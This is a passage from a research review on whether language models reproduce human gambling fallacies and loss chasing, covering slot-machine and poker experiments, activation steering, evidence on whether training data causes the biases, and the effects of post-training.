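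Lee and colleagues told the models that the slot machine was a losing game and that stopping at once was best. This nearly ended Gemini's bankruptcies but not LLaMA's, and Gemma's bankruptcy rate when it chose its own stakes fell from 15% to zero. The two GPT models had no bankruptcies in this test even without the instruction, but they had gone bankrupt in 40% and 56% of games with the same $70 maximum when the prompt included all five additions. Their bankruptcies therefore depended more on the wording of the prompt than on any fixed tendency to chase losses.

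Giving only the numbers seems to help less. Two of the additions state the payout and the win rate, which are enough to work out the expected value. Among prompts with the same number of additions, bankruptcy rates were 5 to 8 percentage points lower when both numbers were included. However, including both leaves less room for the target and the instruction to maximise reward. Those additions made models take more risk, so the improvement could come from leaving them out.

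Lee and colleagues also put an example game in the prompt, in which the player either bet cautiously or raised the stakes. When the models could choose their stakes, Gemini went bankrupt in 21% of games after the cautious example and 52% after the one with rising stakes. The other four models showed no clear difference, and LLaMA went bankrupt in about 82% of games after either example. This is limited support for the idea that models chase losses by imitation. Both examples contained an arithmetic error that overstated the balance after a win, by $20 in the cautious game and $40 in the one with rising stakes. The larger error made raising the stakes look more profitable, which may be what Gemini responded to.

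### Changing the stake from inside the model

Lee and colleagues also looked for a cause of risky betting inside Gemma and LLaMA. A model's activations are the numbers it computes as it processes a prompt. The researchers recorded them at each decision and picked out the rounds where the bet-to-balance ratio was unusually high or low for that balance and round number. They subtracted the average activations in the low-ratio rounds from those in the high-ratio rounds. The difference is called a direction, and researchers can add it to a model's activations or remove it while the model decides.

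Removing the direction lowered Gemma's average ratio from 6.6% to 2.8% and LLaMA's from 21.1% to 15.9%. Adding it raised both ratios. Gemma's increase was 4.4 standard deviations above the average for twenty random directions of the same size. LLaMA's bets also rose clearly at the strongest setting, though that comparison used only five random directions. This is good evidence that the activations help determine how much the models bet.

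But the direction concerns bet size in general, because Lee and colleagues built it from large and small bets regardless of the previous result. Its only link to loss chasing is on Gemma, where each step of added strength raised the ratio by 1.2 percentage points more after a loss than after a win. In a separate run, the average effect per step was about 4.6 points, so most of the effect did not depend on losing.

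The researchers built a second direction to predict risky bets from the activations, but adding or removing it did not change the stake. A model can contain information about a coming bet without that information causing the bet. Finding a direction that controls bet size is far too little evidence for the conclusion, in the first version of the paper, that AI systems "have developed human-like addiction mechanisms at the neural level".

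### Models from 2026

No published study appears to have repeated the slot-machine experiments with models released in 2026, but a poker study provides some indirect evidence. In *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Rong, Huang and colleagues (2026) had six models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, play Texas Hold'em. They measured how often each model chose to put chips into a hand and how often it raised before the first shared cards appeared.

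The models had clearly different styles. At a table of its own copies, GPT-5.4 entered about 45% of hands, while the three most cautious models entered 18 to 23%. Most models became more cautious when the researchers gave them fewer chips and left the other players' chips unchanged. Most also entered fewer hands when the compulsory bets rose from 10 chips to as many as 200, although Gemini 3.1 Pro hardly changed.

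This counts against the idea that running low on money makes current models desperate. It isn't a direct test of loss chasing, because the player with fewer chips hadn't lost any. Taking more risk can also be the better strategy in poker, unlike on a slot machine. When the six models played each other, GPT-5.4 entered even more hands than before and won 31% of all hands, more than any other model.

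*Poker Arena* (2026) includes a measure that does depend on an actual loss. Its "composure" score compares a model's usual play with its next seven hands after a bad beat, such as losing a hand that it had a better than 60% chance of winning when it had put in the most chips. The score is

1 − min(1, 0.6 × change in participation + 0.4 × change in aggression),

where both changes are relative to the model's usual level. If a model that normally enters 40% of hands enters 52% after bad beats, and its aggression rises from 1.80 to 2.10, the score is 0.75. A model whose play doesn't change scores 1.

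The score can detect a reaction to a loss, but it measures the size of the change and not its direction. A model that becomes timid after losing would score as badly as one that tries to win the chips back. Chance also has a large effect over seven hands. A player with a constant 40% chance of entering each hand would differ from that rate by about 15 percentage points in a typical stretch of seven, so the score needs many bad beats to be reliable.

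At least one current model has bet on real odds using a rule that prevents loss chasing if followed. In most of its runs through Grady and colleagues' football season, GPT-5.4 staked a flat 4 to 8% of its money, so it bet fewer dollars after a loss.

### Open and settled losses

Whether people chase a loss depends partly on whether they think of it as final, which economists call the realization effect. In experiments by Alex Imas, people took more risk after a loss that was still open, like a fall in the price of a share they hadn't sold, and less risk once the money had changed hands. Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, note that this helps explain why earlier studies disagreed about whether losses make people take more risk. Later research also found the effect in casino records and after gains. It seems to require gambles with a small chance of a large win.

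The usual explanation is that people combine a loss with the next bet until the loss is settled, then start afresh. Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 estimates show how combining the two can change a decision. In their formula, a gain of *x* dollars is worth *x*^0.88 and a loss of *x* dollars is worth −2.25 × *x*^0.88. Suppose someone is $50 down and can bet another $50 on a fair coin.

If the loss is open, stopping means being $50 down, which is worth −70. Betting leads to either breaking even or being $100 down, worth −65 on average. The bet is more attractive. If the loss is settled, stopping is worth 0, while the bet is an even chance of winning or losing $50, worth about −20 on average. The same person now refuses. (The calculation leaves out the formula's adjustments to probabilities, which wouldn't change either choice.)

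Walsh and Barkett gave several language models short descriptions of gains and losses, some still open and some settled. The models chose a stake for their next session, from 1 to 1,000 Swiss francs, and a level of risk from 1 to 5. They collected about 53,500 usable stakes across eleven situations.

The answers depended on the situation but didn't follow the human pattern. Stakes rose after large open losses, as they would in people, but fell after small ones. Stakes also rose with the size of settled losses, though people would be expected to bet less after these.

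Walsh and Barkett found that the models bet more after a larger settled loss than after a small one. They did not compare settled losses with open losses of the same size, so their result does not show whether settling a loss made the models bolder or more careful. The models were also responding to losses described to them rather than losing in a game they had played.

Walsh and Barkett found that Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, did distinguish open from settled losses internally. A direction in its activations separated the two, even in new descriptions written by another model. Pushing the activations along that direction barely changed the stakes. The average rose by 7 to 15 francs whether the push was towards "settled" or "open", and the median didn't change.

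Gemma's activations reflected whether a loss was settled, but there is no sign that this affected its next bet. Similarly, the direction in Lee and colleagues' experiments predicted risky bets but couldn't change them. A casino player may calm down after cashing in the remaining chips and accepting the loss, but so far there is no evidence that closing the account would have the same effect on a language model.

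## Do the errors come from human text?

The claim that language models inherited gambling fallacies from people rests on an argument with four steps:

1. Human writing contains the fallacies.
2. Learning to predict that writing teaches a model to reproduce them.
3. Post-training leaves them in place.
4. So when a finished model makes one of these errors, it inherited the error from human writing.

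The conclusion doesn't follow from the other three statements. Two students can give the same wrong answer without copying if the question misleads them both.

### The fallacy and its correction in the same text

In the best-known story about the gambler's fallacy, black came up 26 times in a row at a Monte Carlo casino in 1913, and people began betting heavily on red after about 15 (Sun, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2015, *Latent structure in random sequences drives neural learning toward a rational bias*). A page that tells this story describes the gamblers' mistake, but it also reports that black kept coming up and may explain why the streak didn't make red more likely.

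*CogBias* asserts that human biases are "pervasively reflected in human-generated text" without measuring how often text commits the gambler's fallacy and how often it corrects it. Even a count would not settle what a model learns, because the model can learn the error and the correction as belonging to different settings. The probability it gives to a line of text is roughly

P(line) = sum over settings of P(setting, given the prompt) × P(line, given the setting).

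Suppose that after a roulette wheel lands on black six times in a row, a character in a novel has a 60% chance of saying that red is due, while a textbook has a 1% chance of endorsing the idea. If a prompt is 80% likely to come from a textbook and 20% likely to come from a novel, the chance that the text goes on to say red is due is about 13%. If the prompt opens at a roulette table and is 95% likely to come from a novel, the chance rises to 57%.

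A model that imitates human text could therefore pass a probability exam and still commit the fallacy in a casino story. Post-trained models seem to depend less on the setting than such a model would. For example, the older models that Bini and colleagues tested answered preference questions only slightly less rationally when told to think like an ordinary retail investor.

### Errors that appeared and then disappeared

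Some of the best evidence that older models made human-like mistakes comes from tests unrelated to gambling. In *Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models*, Hagendorff and Fabi (2023) gave models 150 puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In one, a rice cooker and a food processor cost $200 together, and the food processor costs $40 more. It is tempting to answer that the rice cooker costs $160, but it costs $80. Another 50 questions contained a false assumption, such as asking where whales have their gills. Research assistants wrote new versions of the well-known puzzles so models could not simply recall the answers.

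The models tested are all old now. The earliest, such as GPT-1, mostly gave answers that were neither tempting nor correct. As models grew, they gave the tempting wrong answer more often. LLaMA did so 63% of the time, and OpenAI's text-davinci models 84.5% of the time on average. These errors largely disappeared in ChatGPT and GPT-4, which answered 79.5% and 97% of the 200 questions correctly, compared with 10.5% for text-davinci-003.

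Hagendorff and Fabi think human-made text only partly explains the errors, because the models made them on new questions. The models may also have been continuing patterns in the questions. One puzzle states that 2 cleaners need 2 hours to clean 2 rooms and asks how long 5 cleaners need for 5 rooms. The wrong answer, "5 hours", continues the pattern of numbers. When the researchers broke the pattern by changing one of the numbers, text-davinci-003 answered 86% of these puzzles correctly. A program that has learned to continue patterns could make this mistake even if no person had ever made it in writing.

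The questions with false assumptions suggest a different kind of influence from text. Text-davinci-003 answered as if the false assumption were true 72% of the time, although it had the relevant knowledge in every case the researchers checked. Hagendorff and Fabi attribute this to the training text containing few examples of people answering a question by challenging it, because people seldom do so. If they are right, the model learned the error from human conversation without copying a human belief, since people who write answers to questions about whales don't generally think that whales have gills.

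The sudden improvement is also evidence against the idea that later training leaves human-like errors in place. Hagendorff and Fabi suspect that training on step-by-step reasoning and on human feedback caused the improvement, but OpenAI had not published enough detail for them to check.

### A citation that doesn't support the claim

*CogBias* cites the journal version of this study, which has Michal Kosinski as a third author, as evidence of an inherited gambler's fallacy. But the study didn't test the gambler's fallacy, since it had no coins, bets or random sequences to predict. *CogBias* also says it showed anchoring and framing effects, which it didn't test either.

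*CogBias* cites one other work at this point, by Talboy and Fuller. It concerns statistical reasoning about samples, which is different from expecting a streak to end. The reference list gives this work the title of a different paper, by Suzgun and colleagues, so readers would struggle to check it.

None of the four datasets in *CogBias* tests for the gambler's fallacy. The dataset for the family of biases that includes the fallacy instead tests whether irrelevant features, such as the order of two answers, affect which answer a model prefers.

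*CogBias* also argues that biases probably come from training data, because three models from different companies show similar ones. But the models have more in common than data, since all three learned by predicting the next token and were later trained to act as assistants. The paper is more careful in its appendix, where it acknowledges that a causal claim about training would need experiments on models trained in different ways.

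### Swapping the later training between models

*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) is the most direct attempt to trace cognitive biases to a stage of training. Pretraining is the next-token training that produces a base model. The researchers used two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, both small and old by current standards, and two instruction datasets. Tulu-2, normally used with OLMo, consists of conversations. Flan, normally used with T5, consists of single questions and answers covering more than a thousand language tasks.

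Researchers trained two base models, OLMo and T5, on each of two instruction datasets, Tulu and Flan. If the instruction data cause the biases, OLMo trained on Tulu should have biases similar to those of T5 trained on Tulu. If the biases come from pretraining, they should be similar to those of OLMo trained on Flan.

Chance also affects training. A random seed is a number that determines, among other things, the order of the training examples. Itzhak and colleagues used three seeds for each of the four combinations, for a total of twelve models. To reduce computation, they trained a limited set of added parameters instead of the whole model, and cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000.

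They measured 32 biases by comparing answers to matched prompts. To test anchoring, for example, they asked what share of some testing equipment a manager should allocate to a new procedure. In a second version, they first asked whether the manager intends to allocate more than 74%. If the added question raised the model's answer, the bias score was positive. Scores range from −1 to 1, and they treated anything within 0.088 of zero as no clear bias. Thirty of the biases had 1,000 test cases each.

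Each model then had a list of 32 scores, which could be compared with the other models' lists. One measure of similarity, the silhouette score, compares how close each model is to its own group with how close it is to the other group. It is 1 for tight, well-separated groups and about 0 for groups that overlap completely.

| How the models are grouped | Using one score per bias | Using separate scores for each scenario |
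|---|---|---|
| By base model | 0.104 | 0.066 |
| By instruction data | 0.028 | 0.034 |
| At random | 0.014 | 0.006 |

Grouping by base model worked better on both versions and on the other measures the researchers tried. But a score of 0.104 is low. With one score per bias, models with different base models were on average only about 12% further apart than models with the same one. The base model had more influence than the instruction data, but it left most of the variation unexplained.

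Itzhak and colleagues found the same order in six models that other teams had built from Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B, with silhouette scores of 0.096 when the models were grouped by base model and 0.014 when they were grouped by instruction data. This is limited support because six models can form two groups of three in only ten ways, so even the best possible grouping would come up by chance one time in ten.

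The random seed made a large difference to some biases. Three copies of T5 trained on Flan with different seeds scored −0.01, 0.05 and 0.52 for preferring the status quo, so a researcher who tested only one copy could have reported a strong bias or none.

### No gambling fallacy among the 32

The 32 biases did not include the gambler's fallacy, the hot-hand belief, overpaying for insurance or loss chasing. The table shows results for the four closest biases, averaged over the three seeds. The certainty effect is a preference for a sure result over an uncertain one that is worth more. Loss aversion means giving losses more weight than equal gains, and the illusion of control means overestimating one's influence on outcomes. Escalation of commitment is sunk-cost reasoning applied to a failing project.

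| Bias | OLMo, Tulu | OLMo, Flan | T5, Tulu | T5, Flan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty effect | 0.00 | −0.07 | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| Loss aversion | 0.19 | −0.09 | 0.17 | −0.02 |
| Illusion of control | 0.10 | 0.23 | −0.01 | 0.12 |
| Escalation of commitment | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.04 |

Only the certainty effect follows the base model, and most of its scores are too small to count as a clear bias. Loss aversion follows the instruction data. It was positive with Tulu and close to zero or negative with Flan, whichever base model the researchers used. The exception is the original version of OLMo, which scored −0.02. Its makers also used Tulu but trained the whole model. Still, a pattern that holds across 32 biases may not hold for a particular one, and these four give little reason to expect gambling errors to follow the base model.

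The base models showed hardly any bias before instruction tuning. On three measures (the certainty effect and two forms of judging arguments by whether their conclusions are believable), their scores lay between −0.03 and 0.09. After the original tuning, some were as high as 0.53. Itzhak and colleagues suggest that pretraining creates a hidden tendency that instruction tuning brings out. Alternatively, the base models may have been too poor at answering questions to show any consistent bias. On MMLU, a four-option knowledge test on which guessing scores 25%, OLMo scored 28.6% and T5 23.0%.

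### What "from pretraining" leaves open

Even if gambling errors followed the base model, they might not come from human text. OLMo and T5 differ in size and internal design as well as training text, and any of these could make their biases differ. Itzhak and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't identify which part of pretraining matters. The candidates they mention are the mix of documents, the filtering and the way the software splits text into tokens.

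If the training text causes the errors, it could do so in different ways. A model might overestimate small probabilities because people who wrote about lotteries overestimated them, or because small probabilities are rare in text and the model was trained on few examples. In the second case, the error would come from human text but would not be copied from a human mistake.

Researchers can narrow down when a bias appears by testing copies of a model saved during pretraining. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) does this for social stereotypes in two open model families, OLMo 2 and Pythia, and finds that the models acquire most of the bias early in pretraining. The same method could show whether the gambler's fallacy appears before or after a model can answer ordinary probability questions. It would be difficult to use at the start of training, because early copies often fail to give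 a valid answer. It also can't identify which documents caused an error.

### A bias learned from real coin tosses

A neural network can develop something like the gambler's fallacy without being trained on human text. Sun and colleagues trained a small network to predict each next toss in a series of 10,000 simulated fair coin tosses. They based its design on how the cortex is thought to combine information over time.

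After training, the researchers examined the units in the layer that made the predictions. Some units responded to repetitions (two heads or two tails in a row) and others to alternations (a head then a tail, or the reverse). There were only about 0.70 repetition units for every alternation unit, although repetitions and alternations are equally common in fair tosses. Treating these counts as the network's sense of how often a coin alternates gives

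1 / (1 + 0.70) ≈ 0.59.

People who judge or invent random sequences behave as if a fair coin switched between heads and tails from one flip to the next 58% to 63% of the time, according to a review that Sun and colleagues cite.

Their explanation is that the patterns really do differ. On average, it takes six tosses to first get two heads in a row, but four to get a head followed by a tail. In both cases the first head takes two tosses on average. A tail then takes another two on average, because it still completes the pattern if extra heads come first. But someone waiting for a second head has to start again whenever a tail appears instead.

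Yet both patterns occur equally often in the long run, about once every four tosses. Repetitions come in bunches, since three heads in a row contain two of them, and the gaps between the bunches are longer. Sun and colleagues found that a simple formula combining the two averages roughly reproduces the ratio of units:

((4 + 4) / (4 + 6))² = 0.64.

This is good evidence that a preference for alternation can come from real random sequences. But 0.59 is a count of units, not a forecast. A network that predicted fair tosses as well as possible would put the chance of heads at 50% after any streak, whatever the waiting times. Sun and colleagues regard the result as the gambler's fallacy emerging from experience, but that requires inferring what the network expects next from how it represents past tosses. Their network also works differently from a language model, which might not develop the same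 imbalance.

### People may learn it the same way

Some psychologists think people's own bias has a similar origin. In 20 tosses of a fair coin, three heads followed by a tail will appear about 75% of the time, but four heads in a row only about 48%. Someone who remembers only short stretches of tosses will therefore have seen the first pattern in more of them. *A Re-Examination of “Bias” in Human Randomness Perception* (Warren, Gostoli and colleagues, 2017) describes this as the idea that apparent errors reflect real features of the environment once we account for the limits of human memory.

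In *Who “Believes” in the Gambler’s Fallacy and why?*, Farmer, Warren and Hahn (2017) tested this by showing all participants the same 200 random outcomes in chunks of 100, 10 or 5. Before and afterwards, participants made up random sequences and judged how random other sequences looked. Chunk size affected their later behaviour as the theory predicted.

If this is right, people and models could share a bias because both learned from real random sequences, without the models copying it from people. This explanation would account for errors about which sequences look typical better than errors about the next toss. In excerpts of real coin tosses, heads and tails are equally likely to follow three heads, however short the excerpts are, as long as nobody selected them for their outcomes. A model that learned to predict such excerpts well would therefore give heads and tails equal probability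 after three heads.

### A model trained only on arithmetic

Preference errors might also arise without human prose. In *Language Models Trained to do Arithmetic Predict Human Risky and Intertemporal Choice*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2024) trained Arithmetic-GPT, a tiny language model with about 10 million parameters, only on computer-generated equations. The million equations were of the kind needed to calculate expected value, such as 30 × 0.79 − 261 × 0.83 = −192.93.

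The researchers then gave it the calculations for gambles that people had chosen between in earlier experiments. They recorded its embeddings, the internal numbers it computed for each gamble, and used them in a regression to predict how often people chose each option. The table shows how much of the variation in human choices each method explained in two collections of experiments, choices13k and cpc18. Prospect theory is Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people choose between gambles.

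| Basis of the prediction | choices13k | cpc18 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic-GPT, realistic numbers | 70.8% | 65.5% |
| Arithmetic-GPT, evenly spread numbers | 69.3% | 63.2% |
| Arithmetic-GPT, realistic numbers but corrupted answers | 61.4% | 33.8% |
| The same network, untrained | 21.0% | 28.4% |
| Llama 3 70B, embeddings of the problem in words | 66.2% | 55.7% |
| Llama 3 70B, its own choices | 14.2% | 8.3% |
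| Prospect theory | 51.5% | 54.2% |
| Difference in expected value | 31.6% | 43.9% |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that human-like biases in language models may come from the training task and from numerical reasoning, with no need for human language. Their results show that a model can produce embeddings that predict human choices without training on human prose. The results are weaker evidence about what causes a model's own errors, because Arithmetic-GPT never chose a gamble itself. A regression fitted to human choices turned its embeddings into predictions.

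The embeddings of Llama 3, an older model, predicted people's choices well, but the model's own choices were very different from people's. So a model can contain the information needed to predict what people will choose without making the same choices itself.

Learning to calculate also accounts for only part of the fit. When the researchers corrupted the answers in the training equations, the model still explained 61.4% of the variation in choices13k, though its result for cpc18 fell by almost half.

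The training data also reflected human influence. In the "realistic" version, each probability appeared about as often as English phrases for it do, so most were near 0 or 1. The sums of money were distributed like payments from British bank accounts. The embeddings from this version showed distortions like those in prospect theory, including a steeper response to losses than to gains. The distortions were weaker when the numbers were evenly spread. A model could therefore pick up a human-like preference from the numbers people commonly use, even if its training text contained no bad decisions.

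The study doesn't address streaks or loss chasing, because Zhu and colleagues left out the trials in which people saw the results of their choices.

### Prompts and goals

A gambling error can also depend on the prompt's instructions. In one of Lee and colleagues' games, models went bankrupt more often when they were prompted to set their own target, and some of their explanations included an unmet target as the reason to keep playing. Pursuing a goal could produce such behaviour even in a model that had never read about gambling.

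This doesn't rule out inheritance. The request for a target may make the prompt look more like a story about a gambler, and so elicit behaviour the model learned from such stories. Researchers could test whether the goal or the gambling setting causes the risk-taking by giving the model a similar goal outside a casino. If it takes the same risks when it has to reach a target number of deliveries with an unreliable fleet of vans, pursuit of the goal is the more likely explanation. If it takes them only at a slot machine, inheritance from stories about gamblers becomes more plausible.

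### An experiment that could decide the matter

The decisive experiment would be to pretrain the same model several times and change only the text about gambling. Itzhak and colleagues considered a more general form of this, pretraining one model on different collections of text, but rejected it as too costly. Four versions would be enough for a first test of the gambler's fallacy:

| Training text | Expected result if models copy the error from people |
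|---|---|
| Everything | The usual error |
| Without passages that commit the fallacy | A smaller error |
| Without passages that correct it | A larger error |
| Without an equal amount of unrelated text | The usual error |

The last version is needed because removing any text could change a model slightly. All four models should have the same design, starting parameters and document order, apart from the removed documents. The researchers should test each one as a base model and again after identical post-training. Differences between the base models that disappeared after post-training would suggest that the models had inherited the error but post-training had overwritten it, as Binz and colleagues propose for human biases in general.

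Each version would also need several runs. In Itzhak and colleagues' experiments, scores for the same bias typically had a standard deviation of about 0.10 to 0.13 across seeds. With a standard deviation of 0.10 and three runs of each version, the difference between two versions would have a standard error of about 0.08, so the experiment could easily miss an effect of 0.1. Ten runs of each would reduce the standard error to about 0.045. Scores might vary more across pretraining runs, because Itzhak and colleagues changed the seed only for instruction tuning.

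Finding the passages would be the hardest part. A filter could catch "red is due", but the same idea appears when a sports commentator says that a striker is due a goal, or when someone makes up a list of coin flips that alternates too often. If a model trained without gambling text still made the error, it could have learned it from these other sources. Researchers could remove those too, or add invented passages that express the fallacy and test whether the error grows with the number added. Training a model only on real coin tosses and arithmetic would show how much of the error remains without human prose.

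The other errors would need their own versions of the experiment. Text about blackjack includes a lot of advice to refuse insurance, so removing all text about blackjack might make a model more likely to buy it. To avoid confusing loss chasing with a failure to stop, researchers could use the slot machine with a 40% chance of winning.

Researchers could use less compute by starting from a partly trained open model and continuing its training on the different sets of text. They could use OLMo 2 or Pythia, which both have public copies from many stages of pretraining. If adding passages containing the fallacy made the error larger, this would show that models can learn it from text. If removing them from the remaining training made no difference, the result would be harder to interpret, because the model might have already learned the error from earlier text.

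## Do reasoning and further training reduce the errors?

Post-training can weaken, preserve or worsen any gambling errors a base model has learned from text. The prompt can also change how a model bets. Possible remedies are RL from human ratings, RL on results that a program can check, written reasoning, training on worked examples, and warnings in the prompt. Most of the evidence on them concerns decisions under risk in general, not the four gambling errors, so it matters which part of a decision each remedy changes.

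### Post-trained models predict people less well

Binz and colleagues ran the largest comparison of base and post-trained models. They assembled Psych-201, a collection of transcripts from hundreds of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants and almost 26 million responses. A model reads a participant's session up to a given response and assigns a probability to what the person did next. The score is the negative logarithm of that probability, so a lower score means a better prediction.

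Base models from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families predicted people better than their post-trained versions did in almost every comparison. The average difference was small, at *d* = 0.11 for instruction tuning and *d* = 0.14 for reasoning training, where *d* is the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation. But for instruction-tuned Qwen models, the gap grew with each generation, from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. The base models improved over the same period, so the gap grew because of changes in post-training.

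A model can become less human-like without making fewer gambling errors. Suppose 70% of people guess tails after three heads. A model that gives tails a 70% chance of being the next guess scores 0.61 on average, where a lower score means a closer match to people. A model that expects no bias and gives tails 50% scores 0.69, as does a model that exaggerates the bias and gives tails 86%. By this measure, both are equally unlike people, although one underestimates the bias and the other overestimates it.

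The models were also predicting people's choices, which can be very different from a model's own, as they were for Llama 3 in Zhu and colleagues' study. Binz and colleagues report results for broad domains such as reasoning and risky choice, but not separately for any gambling fallacy.

Further training can also make a model more human-like, so its effect depends on which answers it rewards. Binz and colleagues tested Centaur, a model fine-tuned on human responses from an earlier version of the collection. Centaur predicted people's responses better than its base model did, even on new tasks (*d* = 0.28).

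### Lotteries and repeated games

Post-training seems to help with predictions about simple gambles. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, compared 120 pairs of open models, each a base model and its post-trained version. For 1,001 choices between two lotteries, the post-trained model's predictions correlated better with people's choices in 62 of 90 usable pairs. But in multi-round games, such as bargaining and the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the base model did better in 213 of 235 comparisons.

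The difference appeared even within a single game. In bargaining, post-trained models won 61 comparisons to 32 in the first round, but base models won 82 to 4 from the second round on.

Shapira and colleagues conclude that post-training moves a model's predictions towards what people ought to do. This makes the predictions more accurate when people mostly choose sensibly, as they often do in a simple lottery, and less accurate when people retaliate or respond to an opponent's reputation. In one-shot games, post-trained models' predictions had an average correlation of 0.41 with the game-theoretic solution, compared with 0.28 for base models, which gives the explanation some support. Shapira and colleagues report no similar check against expected value for the lotteries, so the explanation is less certain there.

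Different measures may partly explain why the lottery result seems to contradict Binz and colleagues, who found that post-training made predictions worse in every domain. Suppose people choose a gamble 60% of the time in one problem and 40% in another, and a model predicts 95% and 5%. The correlation is perfect because the model gets the order right, but the logarithmic score is poor because the model is far too confident. Overconfidence can't explain all of Binz and colleagues' results, though, since post-trained models were also worse at picking the most likely response.

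Streak beliefs and loss chasing are reactions to past results, which makes them more like behaviour in the repeated games than choices in the lotteries. If post-training makes models expect less retaliation, it might also weaken other reactions to history. However, responding to an opponent's past behaviour is reasonable because an opponent, unlike a slot machine, remembers earlier rounds, so a model that stopped doing so would not necessarily be a better gambler.

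### Learning from people's ratings

Reinforcement learning from human ratings could correct a gambling error if raters prefer sound answers, or strengthen it if they prefer answers that match their own intuitions. It can also make the model give an answer almost every time, even if only a modest majority of raters prefer it.

The usual method fits a score to each answer so that

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score of A − score of B))).

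If three out of four ratings favour "red is due" over the correct answer, its score is higher by ln 3, or about 1.1. The language model then learns to produce answers with high scores without moving too far from where it started. As Shapira and colleagues explain, the ideal result of this training is

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(score / *τ*),

where a smaller *τ* lets the model move further. With *τ* = 0.25, a score advantage of ln 3 multiplies the odds by 3⁴ = 81. A model that began by giving the two answers equally often would end up giving the wrong one about 99% of the time, although a quarter of the ratings were against it.

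Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*. They used ratings from simulated biased raters to train Mistral-7B, a small, old model, on about 29,000 test cases covering 29 biases. Before training, the model chose the unbiased answer 42.4% of the time. This fell to 1.8% when the simulated raters favoured the biased answer three times out of four. When the ratings were evenly split, it was 47.9%, close to where it began. A minority of biased raters might therefore do little harm, as long as most ratings on the same kind of question are sound.

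Horter and colleagues also tested a remedy. A second language model estimates the probability *D* that the preferred answer reflects a bias, and the rating gets the weight

1 / (1 + exp(−*k*(*θ* − *D*))),

where *θ* is the level of suspicion at which the weight falls to one half and *k* determines how sharply it falls. With *θ* = 0.5 and *k* = 10, for example, a rating that is 90% likely to be biased has a weight of 0.02 and one that is 10% likely has a weight of 0.98. With this change, the model chose the unbiased answer 67.6% of the time after training on the same three-to-one ratings.

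The remedy works only for biases that the second model can identify. For types of bias that it identified more than 85% of the time, the share of unbiased answers was over 80 percentage points higher than with ordinary training. For types where it did little better than guessing, the gain was at most 1 point.

The gambler's fallacy appears only in a smaller experiment, as one of eight biases in a set of 205 questions. The second model in that experiment was ChatGPT 5.2 Thinking, which recognised each bias at least 93% of the time. The trained model answered 49.2% of the test questions correctly, compared with about 10% after ordinary training on the biased ratings. But the test had only 21 questions across all eight biases, so it provides very little evidence about the gambler's fallacy. It also does not show whether real raters prefer fallacious answers about gambling. A rater who reads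 two answers side by side may find a clear explanation of independence persuasive.

### Do ratings make models gamble like people?

In *Developmental trajectories of decision making and affective dynamics in large language models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether training methods such as RL from human ratings make models take risks more like people do. They compared 747 people with four older OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1. Each model completed 30 sessions of 90 choices between a sure number of points and a gamble with two equally likely outcomes.

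GPT-4.1, the newest model, gambled about as often as people did, but its choices had a different pattern. Wang and colleagues estimated its loss aversion at 0.57, down from 2.72 in GPT-3.5, on a scale where 1 means losses and gains count equally. The human estimate was close to those of the two models in between.

If we ignore the estimate's other parameters, GPT-3.5 would accept an even chance of winning 40 points only if the possible loss was below about 15 points. GPT-4.1 would accept a possible loss of up to 70, although a loss that size would make the gamble lose 15 points on average. Wang and colleagues suggest that newer training rewards mathematically correct answers, which would reduce loss aversion. That might explain a fall in the weight on losses to 1, where losses and gains count equally, but GPT-4.1's weight of 0.57 is an error in the opposite direction because it counts losses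 less than gains.

The study therefore gives the conjecture only partial support. It can't show that ratings caused the changes, because the four models differ in many other ways. Bini et al. and Mikaelson et al. also found opposite trends in newer models. Wang et al.'s estimates don't measure loss chasing, because their formula for choices leaves out the result of the previous gamble.

### Rewarding results

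RL on checkable results doesn't depend on raters' intuitions. Schmied and colleagues used it to reduce the knowing-doing gap they had measured in older Gemma2 models, which often calculated the right button and then pressed another. The model writes out its reasoning and then acts, and the reward applies to both together. A correct calculation gets less reward if the model then presses the wrong button, so the model learns to act on what it has worked out.

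Schmied and colleagues trained models this way on games with unknown rewards and on tic-tac-toe. The gap narrowed, and the models tried more of the options they knew little about. This exploration helps when the best option is unknown, but at a slot machine with known losing odds it only adds losing bets.

Rewards from gambling are also noisy. On Lee and colleagues' slot machine, where a $1 bet loses ten cents on average, a player still has about a 35% chance of being ahead after ten bets. The chance falls to about 22% after 100 bets and about 1% after 1,000. If training compares betting with stopping over only a few games, it will often reward the wrong choice. Using each bet's expected value as the reward would avoid this, but the trainer would need to know the odds.

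Rewarding wins can't remove the gambler's fallacy on a fair coin, because every guess wins equally often. Rewarding accurate probabilities would work better. If the penalty is the squared difference between the model's probability for tails and the outcome (1 for tails, 0 for heads), a model that gives 70% has an average penalty of 0.29, while one that gives 50% has 0.25.

The choice of reward also affects how much a model stakes. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested five models, now old, on a game with ten boxes. Each box is red or blue, and one hides a coin. The player sees how many boxes are each colour, picks a colour and stakes between 5% and 95% of the current score. The two reasoning models, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1, almost always picked the more common colour and staked about 90%, whether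 the split was six to four or nine to one. People picked the less common colour more often than the models did, but they staked about 25% on a six-to-four split and more as the odds improved.

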